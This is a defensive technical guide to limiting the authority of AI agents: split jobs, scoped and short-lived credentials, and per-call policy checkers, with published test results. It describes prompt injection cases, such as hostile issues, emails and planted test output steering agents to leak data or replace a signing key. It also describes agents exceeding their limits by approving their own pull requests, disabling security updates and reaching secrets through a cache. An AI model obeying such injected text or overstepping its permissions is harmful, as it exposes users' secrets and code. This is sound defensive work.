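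### An issue-labelling agent before and after

Suppose a team has an agent that adds labels such as "bug" or "billing" to new issues. Its original set-up resembles Cline's.

| | Before | After: reading job | After: writing job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text | The whole issue | The whole issue | Only the proposed labels |
| Tools | A shell and access to GitHub | None, because the job hands it the issue's text | A fixed script with no model |
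| GitHub token | Reads code and edits issues | Reads issues | Edits issues |
| Model key | In the job, where the agent can read it | In a proxy outside the agent's environment | None |
| Network | Unrestricted | The proxy only | GitHub only |
| Cache | Shared with the release workflow | None | None |

The writing job's token can also comment on and close issues, because GitHub has no permission for labels alone. The script therefore limits the job to adding labels, and the agent must have no way to change the script. The script also takes the issue's number from GitHub's record of the event that started the workflow. If it took the number from the proposal, a stranger could relabel any issue in the repository.

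If the script accepts up to two labels from a list of 12, the agent can propose no label, one of 12 single labels or one of 66 pairs. That makes 79 possible results, few enough for the team to consider each one. The worst remaining outcome should be a wrongly labelled issue, but only if no other program acts on the labels. In the earlier worked example, a bot approved any pull request labelled "routine", so the list can't safely include a label like that.

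The small number of possible results also slows leaks but doesn't prevent them. One choice among 79 carries about 6.3 bits. A random 40-character key, at 6 bits per character, contains 240 bits, so an attacker who fully controlled the agent could in principle extract it through the labels on 39 issues. A free-text comment could reveal the same key at once. Removing the key from the reading job makes theft by this route impossible.

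### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test for deciding whether an agent needs this kind of separation. It considers three properties:

- A: the agent processes input that the team can't trust.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection until models can reliably detect and refuse it. One of its examples is an email assistant that has all three because it reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies.

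The rule catches the common mistake of giving a public-facing agent both a secret and a way to send it out, but a team can easily miscount. Cline's agent had A and C, because it read strangers' issues and could run commands. Its token gave no access to publishing secrets, so a reviewer might have counted only those two properties and missed that the agent could reach the secrets through the cache. To count correctly, the team has to include everything the agent can reach indirectly.

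Applying the rule to one session at a time causes another problem. In the Codex workflow, one stage read outside text, and a later stage with more power took instructions from a file that the earlier one could change. Each stage might have passed the rule separately. A session that reads anything an exposed session has written should therefore count as having A too.

An agent with only two of the properties can also cause serious harm, although Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels every pair "Safe". An agent that reads strangers' pull requests on a public repository and can merge them needs only A and C to put malicious code into the product. An agent with B and C may do damage with no attacker involved, as in the example of the agent that turned off security updates. The rule works better as a minimum requirement than as proof of safety.

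### GitHub's design for agentic workflows

GitHub now offers much of the two-stage design ready-made in its Agentic Workflows, which run on its existing pipeline service. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how these workflows separate the agent from the rest of the job.

The agent runs in a temporary sandbox with read-only permissions. A firewall limits its network connections, and a proxy holds the model key so that the agent has no access to it. To open an issue or post a comment, the agent submits a structured request, which GitHub calls a safe output. A separate job with write permission then carries out the request if the team's settings allow it. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* adds that workflows triggered by pull requests ignore pull requests from forks unless the team chooses to accept them.

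GitHub also runs a check between the two jobs. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the check looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code before anything is published. Part of it relies on an AI model that reads output an attacker may have shaped. In OpenAI's terms, that part is only advisory.

The protections apply only to workflows built with this system. A team that adds a vendor's agent to an ordinary GitHub workflow has to arrange the separation itself. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), which sets out how agents request writes, was still a working draft on 1 October, so details may change.

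An agent with read-only access to code can still leak private data. In July 2026 Noma Security disclosed a proof of concept called GitLost. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* explains that a public issue steered an agentic workflow that could read private repositories and post public comments. The agent didn't need permission to change any code, because it was allowed to post comments and they can contain private data. It had all three properties in Meta's rule.

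The simplest remedy is to give the agent a token that can read only the public repository where the issue appeared. If the agent needs private code to answer an issue, the team can send its answer to a private channel and let a person decide what to publish. Research systems that check each tool call aim to make it safer for an agent to read both private code and text from strangers without involving a person at every step, but a labelling agent doesn't need private code.

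## Replacing standing credentials with narrow, short-lived ones

The labelling agent's token is easy to design because the agent needs one narrow permission and doesn't act on behalf of a particular user. Most agents do, such as one that redeploys a service at a developer's request. The team then has to decide whether the agent uses the developer's permissions or its own, and how long that access lasts.

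### Whose permissions the agent uses

The easiest arrangement is to let the agent act as the user, as coding agents on developers' laptops usually do. The agent then has all of the developer's rights but no more, and the logs don't show which of the two acted. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of an agent that reuses human credentials to make unauthorized changes to production, so the logs point to a person instead of the agent.

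The alternative is to give the agent its own account. Its actions can then be identified in the logs, and the company can disable it without locking out the developer. But one agent often serves many people, so its account needs permissions for all of their tasks. Suppose it works for a checkout team and a billing team. A checkout developer who isn't allowed to read billing's logs could ask the agent to summarise them, and the log service would allow the request because the agent's account has permission. That makes the agent a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler, even though nobody has attacked it.

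Companies can also drift into mixing the two. In its advice on agent permissions, Microsoft warns that teams often can't tell whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or both, and that this can stall an investigation even when the logs are complete. It recommends giving the agent a dedicated identity with a named owner. The team can then tell which agent acted, but it still has to check whether the person who made the request was allowed to make it.

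### The intersection rule

A combined rule avoids both problems. An agent may do only what four separate limits all permit:

allowed authority = user's rights ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ task's scope ∩ resource's policy

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. The agent's ceiling is the most it may ever do, no matter who asks. The task's scope comes from the delegation record, and the resource's policy consists of the conditions the affected system sets for everyone.

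Suppose a checkout developer asks the agent to redeploy the checkout service to a test environment and find out why it keeps failing. The task covers checkout, its test database and the logs of any service that checkout calls.

| Action | User's rights | Agent's ceiling | Task's scope | Resource's policy | May the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redeploy checkout to the test environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
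| Read billing's logs, because checkout calls billing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restart the test database | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Redeploy the search service to the test environment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Redeploy checkout during another team's load test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The redeployment passes because the developer may deploy checkout, the agent may deploy to test environments, the task includes this deployment, and the environment is free. Each of the other actions fails only one check, so removing any of the four checks would let at least one of them through. The second row shows the confused deputy from the previous example, and only the check on the user's rights blocks it.

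The resource should apply its own policy, because that policy still works when an attacker has a valid identity with excessive rights. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who controlled two service principals, which are accounts for programs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The attacker used one of them to attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations within 35 minutes. Its roles permitted the deletions, and the attacker deleted most of the targeted storage accounts, but locks on individual resources and deletion protection on the storage blocked some operations.

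The rule is harder to apply to an agent that runs on a schedule, because no user has made a request. A team could use the rights of whoever created the schedule, or leave user rights out and limit the agent's maximum permissions to what the task needs. The rule also covers only direct permissions, so the team still has to trace what the agent can reach indirectly.

### How a pipeline job gets a cloud token

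A service can't apply an agent's ceiling without knowing which program is making the request. A stored key is poor proof of this, since anyone who copies the key can pose as the program. Workload identity federation replaces the key with a signed statement about the job that is running. With GitHub and a cloud provider, it works as follows:

1. A cloud administrator tells the provider to trust identity tokens from GitHub, and writes a rule that sets out which jobs may use which role.
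2. The job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub issues one only if the workflow file gives the job permission to request it.
3. GitHub signs a token that lists facts about the job, such as its repository, branch and environment. The token also names its audience, the service that should accept it.
4. The job sends the token to the cloud provider.
5. The provider checks GitHub's signature, the expiry time and the audience, and compares the facts with the administrator's rule.
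6. If everything matches, the provider returns a temporary credential for the role, often valid for about an hour.

*Securing Agentic AI Workloads with Microsoft Entra Workload ID*, an article by the IT reseller WWT, takes an example agent from three stored secrets to none, so there is no stored cloud key to leak. The agent's pipeline uses federation, and its connection to company documents uses a managed identity, whose credentials the cloud platform supplies. WWT also restricts where the agent's account can sign in from.

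The administrator's rule now has to restrict access, as the secret used to. GitHub signs identity tokens for every repository it hosts, including an attacker's, so a valid signature proves only that some job on GitHub made the request. The rule should therefore require several specific conditions.

| Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Audience | Another service that receives the job's token could use it to get a cloud credential |
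| Repository and owner | A job in a stranger's repository could take the role |
| Branch | A job on an agent's unreviewed branch could take the role |
| Environment | A job could avoid the reviewers who guard production |
| Workflow file | Any workflow in the repository could take the role, including one meant only for tests |

Wildcards can make these conditions ineffective. A rule that accepts every repository in the company also accepts any that an agent creates later. Names can also pass to new owners, so the numeric identifiers that GitHub gives repositories and owners are safer where the cloud provider can check them.

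Many cloud rules check only the subject of a GitHub token, a line of text that identifies the job. By default, if the job names an environment, the subject includes the environment but not the branch. A rule that accepts the production environment therefore accepts jobs from any branch that GitHub allows to use that environment, so the team also has to restrict the branches in the environment's settings.

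In the earlier worked example, the agent could edit workflow files on its own branch. If production credentials were restricted to a specific branch and environment, a job on the agent's branch would not get one. But once the agent had approved its own pull request, the altered job would run from the main branch and could meet every condition for getting the credential. Federation only verifies where a job came from, so the team still needs independent approval to know that the job's instructions are safe.

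### How a token can name both the user and the agent

Federation identifies the job but not the person it works for. An extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to accounts, can identify both. The extension, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program exchange its tokens for a new one.

In the checkout example, the agent sends an authorization server a subject token representing the developer and an actor token representing the agent. The agent may have obtained the actor token through federation. It also specifies the service and the actions it is requesting. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this developer. It can then issue a token that covers only what the developer's rights, the agent's ceiling and the task's scope all allow. The test environment applies its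 own policy when the agent presents the token.

RFC 8693 supports impersonation and delegation, which match the two identity models. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the developer, so the service can't detect that an agent is involved. With delegation, the token has the developer as its subject and identifies the agent in an "act" field. A team that wants a useful audit trail should ask for delegation.

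The agent can pass on part of its authority by having the server carry out another exchange. Here it assigns a sub-agent to read the logs.

| | Developer's login | Main agent's token | Log reader's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Current actor | None | Main agent | Log reader |
| Earlier actor | None | None | Main agent |
| Scope | Everything the developer may do | Redeploy checkout and read its logs | Read checkout's logs |
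| Lifetime | 8 hours | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

An attacker who takes over the log reader gets ten minutes of access to one service's logs, and the log service can record the developer and both agents.

The standard leaves the scope of the issued token to the authorization server, so the narrowing in the table isn't guaranteed and depends on the company's own policy. The standard also requires services to base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only. If the company wants to refuse requests that have passed through an untrusted agent, the authorization server therefore has to refuse them before it issues the token. An exchange doesn't permanently link the two tokens, so cancelling the main agent's token leaves the log reader's token valid unless the company's system passes the cancellation on.

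OpenAI recommends a similar pattern. When someone gives an agent work, a company creates a task token tied to that person and to the agent's runtime. The agent exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each limited to one resource and action, so the company can refuse an excessive request before issuing a usable credential.

### Keeping secrets out of the agent's context

An agent that can see a credential may copy it somewhere unsafe without an attacker's help. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* describes a study of Claude Code settings files by Apiiro, an application-security company. When a developer approves a command and asks not to be prompted again, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it. Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in copies of these files in 1,994 public GitHub repositories. Common secret scanners often miss these secrets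 because they look for known key formats, and a password in a command can be an ordinary word.

Claude Code uses a setting on the developer's device to keep the file out of repositories, but that setting isn't copied with the project to other devices. Apiiro found the file in 103,617 repositories in all, so about 2% of them exposed a secret.

A credential broker keeps the permanent credential away from the agent. In the strictest form, the agent sends the broker a request such as "redeploy checkout to the test environment". The broker checks the request against the task, adds the credential, contacts the service and returns the result. The agent never receives the credential, so it can't save or publish it. In a looser form, the broker gives the agent a temporary token. The agent can still leak the token, but it only works until it expires.

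The agent can still misuse any access the broker allows. A broker that accepts every request for a service moves the secret but doesn't narrow the agent's access. *One key to the whole dungeon*, a newsletter article, criticizes a Microsoft gateway that entered public preview in July 2026 for a similar problem. The gateway keeps AI companies' keys out of a customer's programs, but one access key for the gateway gives access to every model and tool behind it. A broker should therefore identify each agent and task separately and keep secrets out of its replies.

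Binding a token to a cryptographic key also makes the token harder to use if it is stolen. A bound token contains the key's fingerprint, and the service accepts it only from a program that proves it holds the key. Two IETF standards describe how to do this. RFC 8705 uses the certificate that the program opens its connection with. RFC 9449, known as DPoP, has the program sign a short proof for each request, covering the address, the type of request and the time.

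A thief who finds a bound token in a log can't use it without the matching private key. If the key is in a file next to the token, a thief with access to the device can take both. Storing the key in a security chip prevents copying, but malware on the device may still be able to use the chip to sign its requests.

### What a shorter lifetime gains

A 90-day token is valid 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute one. The difference matters most when a credential leaks and nobody notices. ITPro's *Researchers 'god-tier' flaws and leaked credentials in UK government's open source codebases* describes a Microsoft credential that the Planning Inspectorate, a British public body, left in published code for 18 months. The credential still worked when a researcher found it, and it gave read and write access to the organisation's entire Microsoft 365 estate. A 15-minute token would have expired long before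 then. The Inspectorate fixed the problem within 20 minutes of the report and found no data breach.

Many leaked credentials stay valid for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*. Even a known theft may not lead to a replacement. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that somebody stole pipeline secrets from Microsoft in May 2026, Microsoft apparently never replaced them, and the same attacker seems to have used them again to compromise 73 repositories.

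The ratio of 8,640 overstates the gain for a busy pipeline. If 20 jobs a day each receive a 15-minute token and the tokens never overlap, a live token exists for five hours a day, or 27,000 minutes over 90 days. The total time in which a thief could find a live token therefore falls only by a factor of 4.8. The larger gain is that each stolen token stops working within 15 minutes, even if nobody discovers the theft.

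### Attacks that finish before the token expires

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) disclosed that attackers were using AI agents to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to sign in. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing a company's defences by attacking them. An operator gives ARTEX a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). ARTEX's author published it in July, and attackers had adopted it within weeks.

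In one case, an agent found an application's secret in public code and used it to sign in as that application. Five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store keys and passwords. According to Help Net Security, the agent's first requests failed because they used the wrong version of Key Vault's interface, but it succeeded about 28 seconds later with the right one.

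Accounts differ on whether this agent was running ARTEX. Most reports treat the case as part of the ARTEX campaign, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that five minutes was the time in one observed case, not an average. Other intrusions took longer. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that one group using ARTEX needed almost three hours to get from choosing a target to privileged access.

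The case is a good argument for short-lived credentials, because the agent needed to find a secret that still worked. The five minutes began when the agent started searching, but the secret may have been public for much longer. Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that the same campaign used compromised but still valid application credentials to sign in to other organisations' accounts from 28 October.

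But the case also shows that a 15-minute lifetime gives little protection against a thief who copies a live token. A token stolen at a random moment in its life has at least five minutes left two times out of three. In the earlier Azure case, destroying storage accounts took about seven minutes. Anything the attacker creates with the token, such as a new account, may also outlast it.

Shortening the lifetime of access tokens does little if the application secret behind them is permanent, because an attacker who has the secret can keep requesting new tokens. In both Azure cases the attackers signed in as applications, and in the destructive one Microsoft saw Azure issue five tokens to the service principal responsible.

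After the permanent secret is removed, the device or runner is still allowed to request tokens. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that these versions collected stored secrets and tried to request new Azure and pipeline tokens. StepSecurity, one of the companies that caught them, cautioned that nobody had confirmed that any tokens were issued.

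Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system with this ability "is itself a credential". The effect of each measure therefore depends on what the attacker controls.

| What the attacker has | 90-day key | 15-minute token | 15-minute token bound to a security chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old log or commit | Access for the rest of the 90 days | Almost certainly nothing | Nothing |
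| A fresh copy of the credential | Access for the rest of the 90 days | Access for up to 15 minutes | Nothing without the device |
| Control of the device | Access for the rest of the 90 days, even after losing the device | New tokens for as long as the device can request them | New tokens for as long as the device can request them |

The last row is the reason to limit who can request tokens as well as how long they last. The team can build and test in one pipeline job, deploy from another, and let only the deployment job request an identity token. If one job did everything, a malicious package could request a token too. The deployment job shouldn't install packages or run anything else the build controls, apart from the finished product it deploys.

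On a laptop, the company can require a fresh login or a touch on a hardware key before it issues a token for anything sensitive. It should end the underlying session after a fixed time, even if its tokens keep renewing. For build systems, Paulsen also recommends fresh environments and restricted network access.

### What is settled and what is only proposed

Token exchange, DPoP and certificate-bound tokens are published IETF standards, and OpenID Connect, which many federation systems use, is an OpenID Foundation standard. The federation trust rules that administrators write are specific to each cloud provider. Proposals for applying these mechanisms to AI agents have much less formal standing.

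| Proposal | Status | How to identify an agent | How to delegate to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Industry advice | Its own identity, tied to the version of its code and model | A token that names user and agent, with a scope that narrows at every step |
| Microsoft | Vendor's advice | A stable identity with a named owner and purpose | A minimal role, with extra rights only for the length of a workflow |
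| OpenAI | Vendor's advice | Separate identifiers for the software, the runtime and the task | A task token that the agent exchanges for narrower credentials |
| IETF agent-authentication draft | Individual draft | Existing workload-identity standards | Existing OAuth standards |
| NIST identity project | Draft concept paper and planned demonstration | Open question | Open question |

The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues applies existing standards to agents rather than defining a new protocol. It is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and OpenAI's guide cites version 03 as a work in progress, not an IETF standard. The text may still change after a vendor claims to comply with it.

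NIST, the US standards agency, is at an even earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, list standards that a demonstration project might use, including OAuth and OpenID Connect. One of their possible use cases is an automated deployment pipeline that uses AI agents. They received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November conference session that still describes the project as planned. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of those responses and continues to ask for comments. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the page's current term for AI.)

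The three sets of advice agree that agents shouldn't share accounts or hold permanent credentials, but they differ on what an agent's identity should depend on. Microsoft would keep the identity stable and let only the extra rights expire. CoSAI would tie it to a signed record of the agent's code and model, and block the agent from high-impact actions if either changes. That would catch a tampered agent but not prompt injection, which leaves the code and model unchanged. Every legitimate update would also require a new record. OpenAI's separate identifiers would at least let an investigator see which software was running during a given task.

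Delegation through several agents is the least settled part. CoSAI says that scope should never grow along a chain, and that cancelling one grant should cancel every grant below it. RFC 8693 permits this but doesn't require it, so two products can both support token exchange and still behave differently when someone revokes access. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation should handle agents that act on someone's behalf, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task.

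Chains that cross company boundaries are harder still, since no single authorization server can monitor every step. CoSAI leaves them to the last of its three adoption phases, and NIST's initial project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. A team that needs delegation today can keep every exchange on one authorization server that it controls, and configure that server to refuse wider scopes and record which token each new one came from. It should then cancel a test grant at the top of the chain and check that the log reader at the bottom loses access.

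## Checking each action against the task

A token that covers a single repository and expires in 15 minutes can still allow far more than the job requires. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a program's parser. The agent needs permission to write to the repository, but that permission also lets it edit the release script. The token also can't limit the agent to draft pull requests.

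*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with a bank transfer. A user wants an agent to send $100 to Bob, but OAuth scopes cover types of action, so the bank can only check whether the agent may make transfers. A separate scope for every amount and recipient would be unmanageable. It still wouldn't cover a request to transfer a quarter of another account's balance, because nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance.

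Coding agents can also have more access than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent that connects to GitHub with a classic access token. The agent can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Summarising one repository's issues takes only two read-only tools. A narrower token would suit that task, but the next task might involve writing code.

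Teams can't rely on the model to pick the least powerful tool. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests by Yang and colleagues, who gave 11 agents 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the tests' reviewers discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tool had more privilege, so some real choices may be harder.

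A checker outside the model can instead compare each tool call with the task before the call takes effect. Agent frameworks often lack one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checked whether each call was authorized given its actual arguments.

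### Five levels of narrowing

A team can narrow an agent's authority at five levels. The table applies each one to the parser bug.

| Level | Example of a limit | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The agent has tools for editing files, running tests and opening pull requests, but not for merging | Edits to any file |
| Individual calls | The agent may open one pull request, and only after the tests have run | A pull request that isn't a draft |
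| Arguments | The agent may edit only the parser's file, and the pull request must be a draft | Bad code in the parser's file |
| Returned data | The agent receives test results but no other logs | Hostile text within the test results |
| Sub-agents | The sub-agent that runs the tests can't edit files | Misuse of whatever each sub-agent may do |

Hiding tools is the easiest limit to set up, but it is crude. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares its own checks on the arguments of each tool call with a defence that only removes tools the task doesn't need. The simpler defence stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work, because it had to allow or block each tool entirely.

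### Reusing the permissions a service already defines

A team has to get the policy from somewhere. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, take it from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already publish. Their system works as follows:

1. It groups a service's tools by the scopes that allow them. One group counts as broader than another if it allows the other's tools and more.
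2. It takes the agent's plan for the user's request and finds the smallest set of permissions that covers every planned call. An integer program, a standard method for choosing the cheapest valid combination, does the search.
3. It asks the user to approve any permission in that set that the user hasn't already granted.
4. It checks each call against the granted permissions and forwards permitted calls with the user's credentials, which the agent never receives.

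A program enforces the approved permissions, so nothing the model writes can override the check. Hostile text can still change the agent's plan and therefore the permissions it requests, but the user has to approve them. Once they are approved, the agent may do anything they allow. In the parser bug example, permission to write to the repository would still let the agent edit the release script.

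There may also be more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this. For example, an agent could report test results on GitHub by commenting on a pull request or by setting a status check. Permission to comment may also let it approve pull requests, and permission to set a status check may let it mark its own tests as passed. Neither permission includes the other, so "least privilege" doesn't settle which one to grant, and someone has to decide which risk is worse.

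### Letting a model write the rules

Shi and colleagues use more detailed rules. Each one allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, such as "allow Slack messages only to Alice". A company can write permanent rules by hand, but in the May 2026 version a model writes the rules for each task:

1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the initial policy.
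2. A program checks every call against the policy. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After each call, a model judges whether the policy might need to change. It makes this judgment without seeing the call's result. Only if the answer is yes does a model read the result and propose a new policy.
4. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the two policies.

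A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if it allows nothing new, that is, if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows. Any other change needs approval. In the paper's example, the agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy then narrows automatically to messages sent to that name. A hostile email tells the agent to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. This would require permission to send email, which would expand the policy, so an approver can refuse it even if the email has fooled the model that writes the policy.

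Untrusted text therefore can't affect the initial policy if the user's request is safe, but it can affect later proposals. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned in March that a hostile tool result might lead the update mechanism to relax the policy. The May version prevents this only if the approver is careful, and a team can configure it to approve every expansion automatically. Hostile text could also cause the policy to be narrowed needlessly, which would stop legitimate work without giving the attacker any new permission.

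A company's permanent rules take priority over the model's, so the company could use a permanent rule to forbid any edit to a workflow file. The checker can only enforce rules on calls that pass through it. Shi and colleagues offer a proxy version that requires no change to the agent, but it can't check the agent's built-in tools. Coding agents often use built-in tools to edit files and run commands, so a team would need the version that developers add to the agent's own code.

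### Fixing the limits before the agent reads anything

Another approach derives the limits from the user's request and keeps the agent from changing them. In the design by Sharma and colleagues, called PAuth, each service that receives a call works out for itself what the call should contain. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account:

1. Chase receives the user's request, and a model translates it into an expected call: a payment to Citi equal to the Citi balance divided by four.
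2. Citi returns the balance in an envelope, a signed record of the value and how Citi produced it.
3. The agent sends Chase a payment request with the envelope.
4. Chase checks the signature, recalculates the amount and compares the result with the request.

If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. It asks the user before accepting a payment of $101, or $100 to anyone else. Text that the agent reads during the task can't change Chase's expectation, because Chase didn't get it from the agent. But the design assumes that the user's request is unambiguous, that the user has reviewed it, and that the service's model translates it correctly.

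This works for a payment because the request determines the right answer. "Fix the parser bug" doesn't determine the text of the fix, so GitHub couldn't calculate the expected edit. At most, it could check things like the target branch and whether the pull request is a draft.

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, designed a system for coding called CapScope, which limits the files and commands an agent may use instead of predicting the exact edit:

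1. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call reads the developer's request and the names of the files in the repository. It proposes which files the task should read or write and which commands it should run.
2. Ordinary code validates the proposal and freezes it as a ceiling for the whole task.
3. When the main agent creates a sub-agent, it requests permissions for it. The harness grants only those that fall within the ceiling. It can narrow write access from the `src` folder to `src/parser.py`, for example, but can't widen it.
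4. The harness checks each call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

The last step matters when one sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. In the paper's example, a planted file makes the tests print a false message that tells the agent to replace a signing key in the source code. The repair requires permission to edit source files, so a single policy for the whole task would allow the replacement. Under CapScope, the sub-agent that reads the message can run tests but can't edit anything, so the harness blocks the edit.

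Untrusted text can still influence the system in two ways. An attacker could put instructions in a file's name, which the policy-writing model reads. Bouras and colleagues didn't test this attack. Text that the main agent reads can also affect how it divides the work, and therefore which permissions it passes on within the ceiling.

### Making extra permissions cost something

Sometimes an agent discovers only while working that it needs more access. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which the agent starts with a small baseline and can temporarily obtain more within an envelope that its owner has set. A ceiling forbids certain operations and combinations altogether. The service that issues credentials enforces all of this and charges the agent's budget for any access above the baseline:

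cost per minute = s × the sum of (h × w) over all extra permissions held

Here w measures the permission's power and is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The factor s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent's session already has. For the three-property combination in Meta's Agents Rule of Two, s is 1.5 when the session has one property and 3 when it has two.

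Suppose an agent has one property because it has read issues from strangers. Reading a public repository's code then uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the repository adds a second property, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. In the paper's example, an agent reads for six minutes, then makes a second request and writes for six more. The second request raises the rate from 12 to 14 units a minute, so the total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units.

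The issuer shows these costs to the planner, the part of the agent that chooses its actions, so that it can choose a lower-cost plan or give up access it no longer needs. Checking calls does not remove such access. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping least privilege throughout a grant's life. An agent may make only permitted calls and still hold write access for hours after its last edit.

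Hostile text can make the agent request more access, but it can't change the budget or the ceiling. In the paper's simulated attack, the agent got read access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out. The issuer keeps a record of what the session has read, so the ceiling stopped the agent from publishing anything through a pull request, even after it had lost access to the private code. Like a short token lifetime, the budget limits how long access lasts but can't stop a quick theft.

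### What the tests found

Developers of these designs supplied all of the results below. In each row, "without" means without the proposed check.

| Design and test | Type of task | Model | Attacks that worked | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo | Office assistant: banking, Slack, travel and workspace | GPT-4o | 39.9% without, 1.0% with | About as many tasks completed |
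| Progent on ASB | Ten simulated agent scenarios | GPT-4o | 70.3% without, 3.9% with | About as many tasks completed |
| PAuth on AuthBench | Office assistant and shopping | Four models on the AgentDojo cases | None of 634 altered calls got through | All 100 legitimate tasks accepted |
| CapScope | Coding: five small Python repairs | Qwen3.5-flash | 47 of 75 runs without, 3 of 75 with | 72 of 75 repairs without, 68 of 75 with |

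These figures don't show which design is best, because the tests differed. Progent tested whether attacks could mislead a complete agent, while PAuth tested whether a checker would accept calls that the researchers had altered. CapScope used a different model and deliberately strong attacks.

Progent's result on AgentDojo also depends on the model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some later models resist prompt injection better on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues had set the system to approve every expansion, to simulate a careless user. With a careful human approver, no attack succeeded. They don't report how much time the checks add.

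CapScope provides the only coding results. Bouras and colleagues also tested a fixed list of dangerous actions, like those many teams use, and attacks still worked in 46 of 75 runs. The list missed these attacks because they looked like ordinary edits and commands. A policy written for the task but shared by all the sub-agents reduced the number of successful attacks to 33. The full system, which gave each sub-agent its own permissions, reduced it to three, and all three came through an instruction file that the agent loads automatically.

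The average run took 316 seconds with CapScope and 145 without it. Much of the extra time may have come from agents that kept trying after a refusal, when a person could have stopped them. The tests involved one model and five small bugs, so they don't show how the system would perform on a large change across many files.

MiniScope's evaluation measured permissions, delay and user effort instead of attacks. Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real office applications. Commercial models asked to choose the smallest permission set reached only 70–83% of the best possible result, and open-source models reached 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–7% to running time. Elastic least privilege has no experimental results, only a worked example with invented settings.

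### A policy for the parser bug

The policy below combines parts of these designs for the request "fix the parser bug and open a draft pull request".

| Action | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Read | Open any file in the repository |
| Edit | Change `src/parser.py` and add new files in `tests/parser` |
| Run | Run the parser's tests in a sandbox with no network access or credentials |
| Push | Push to the branch `fix-parser` |
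| Open a pull request | Open one draft from `fix-parser` to the main branch |

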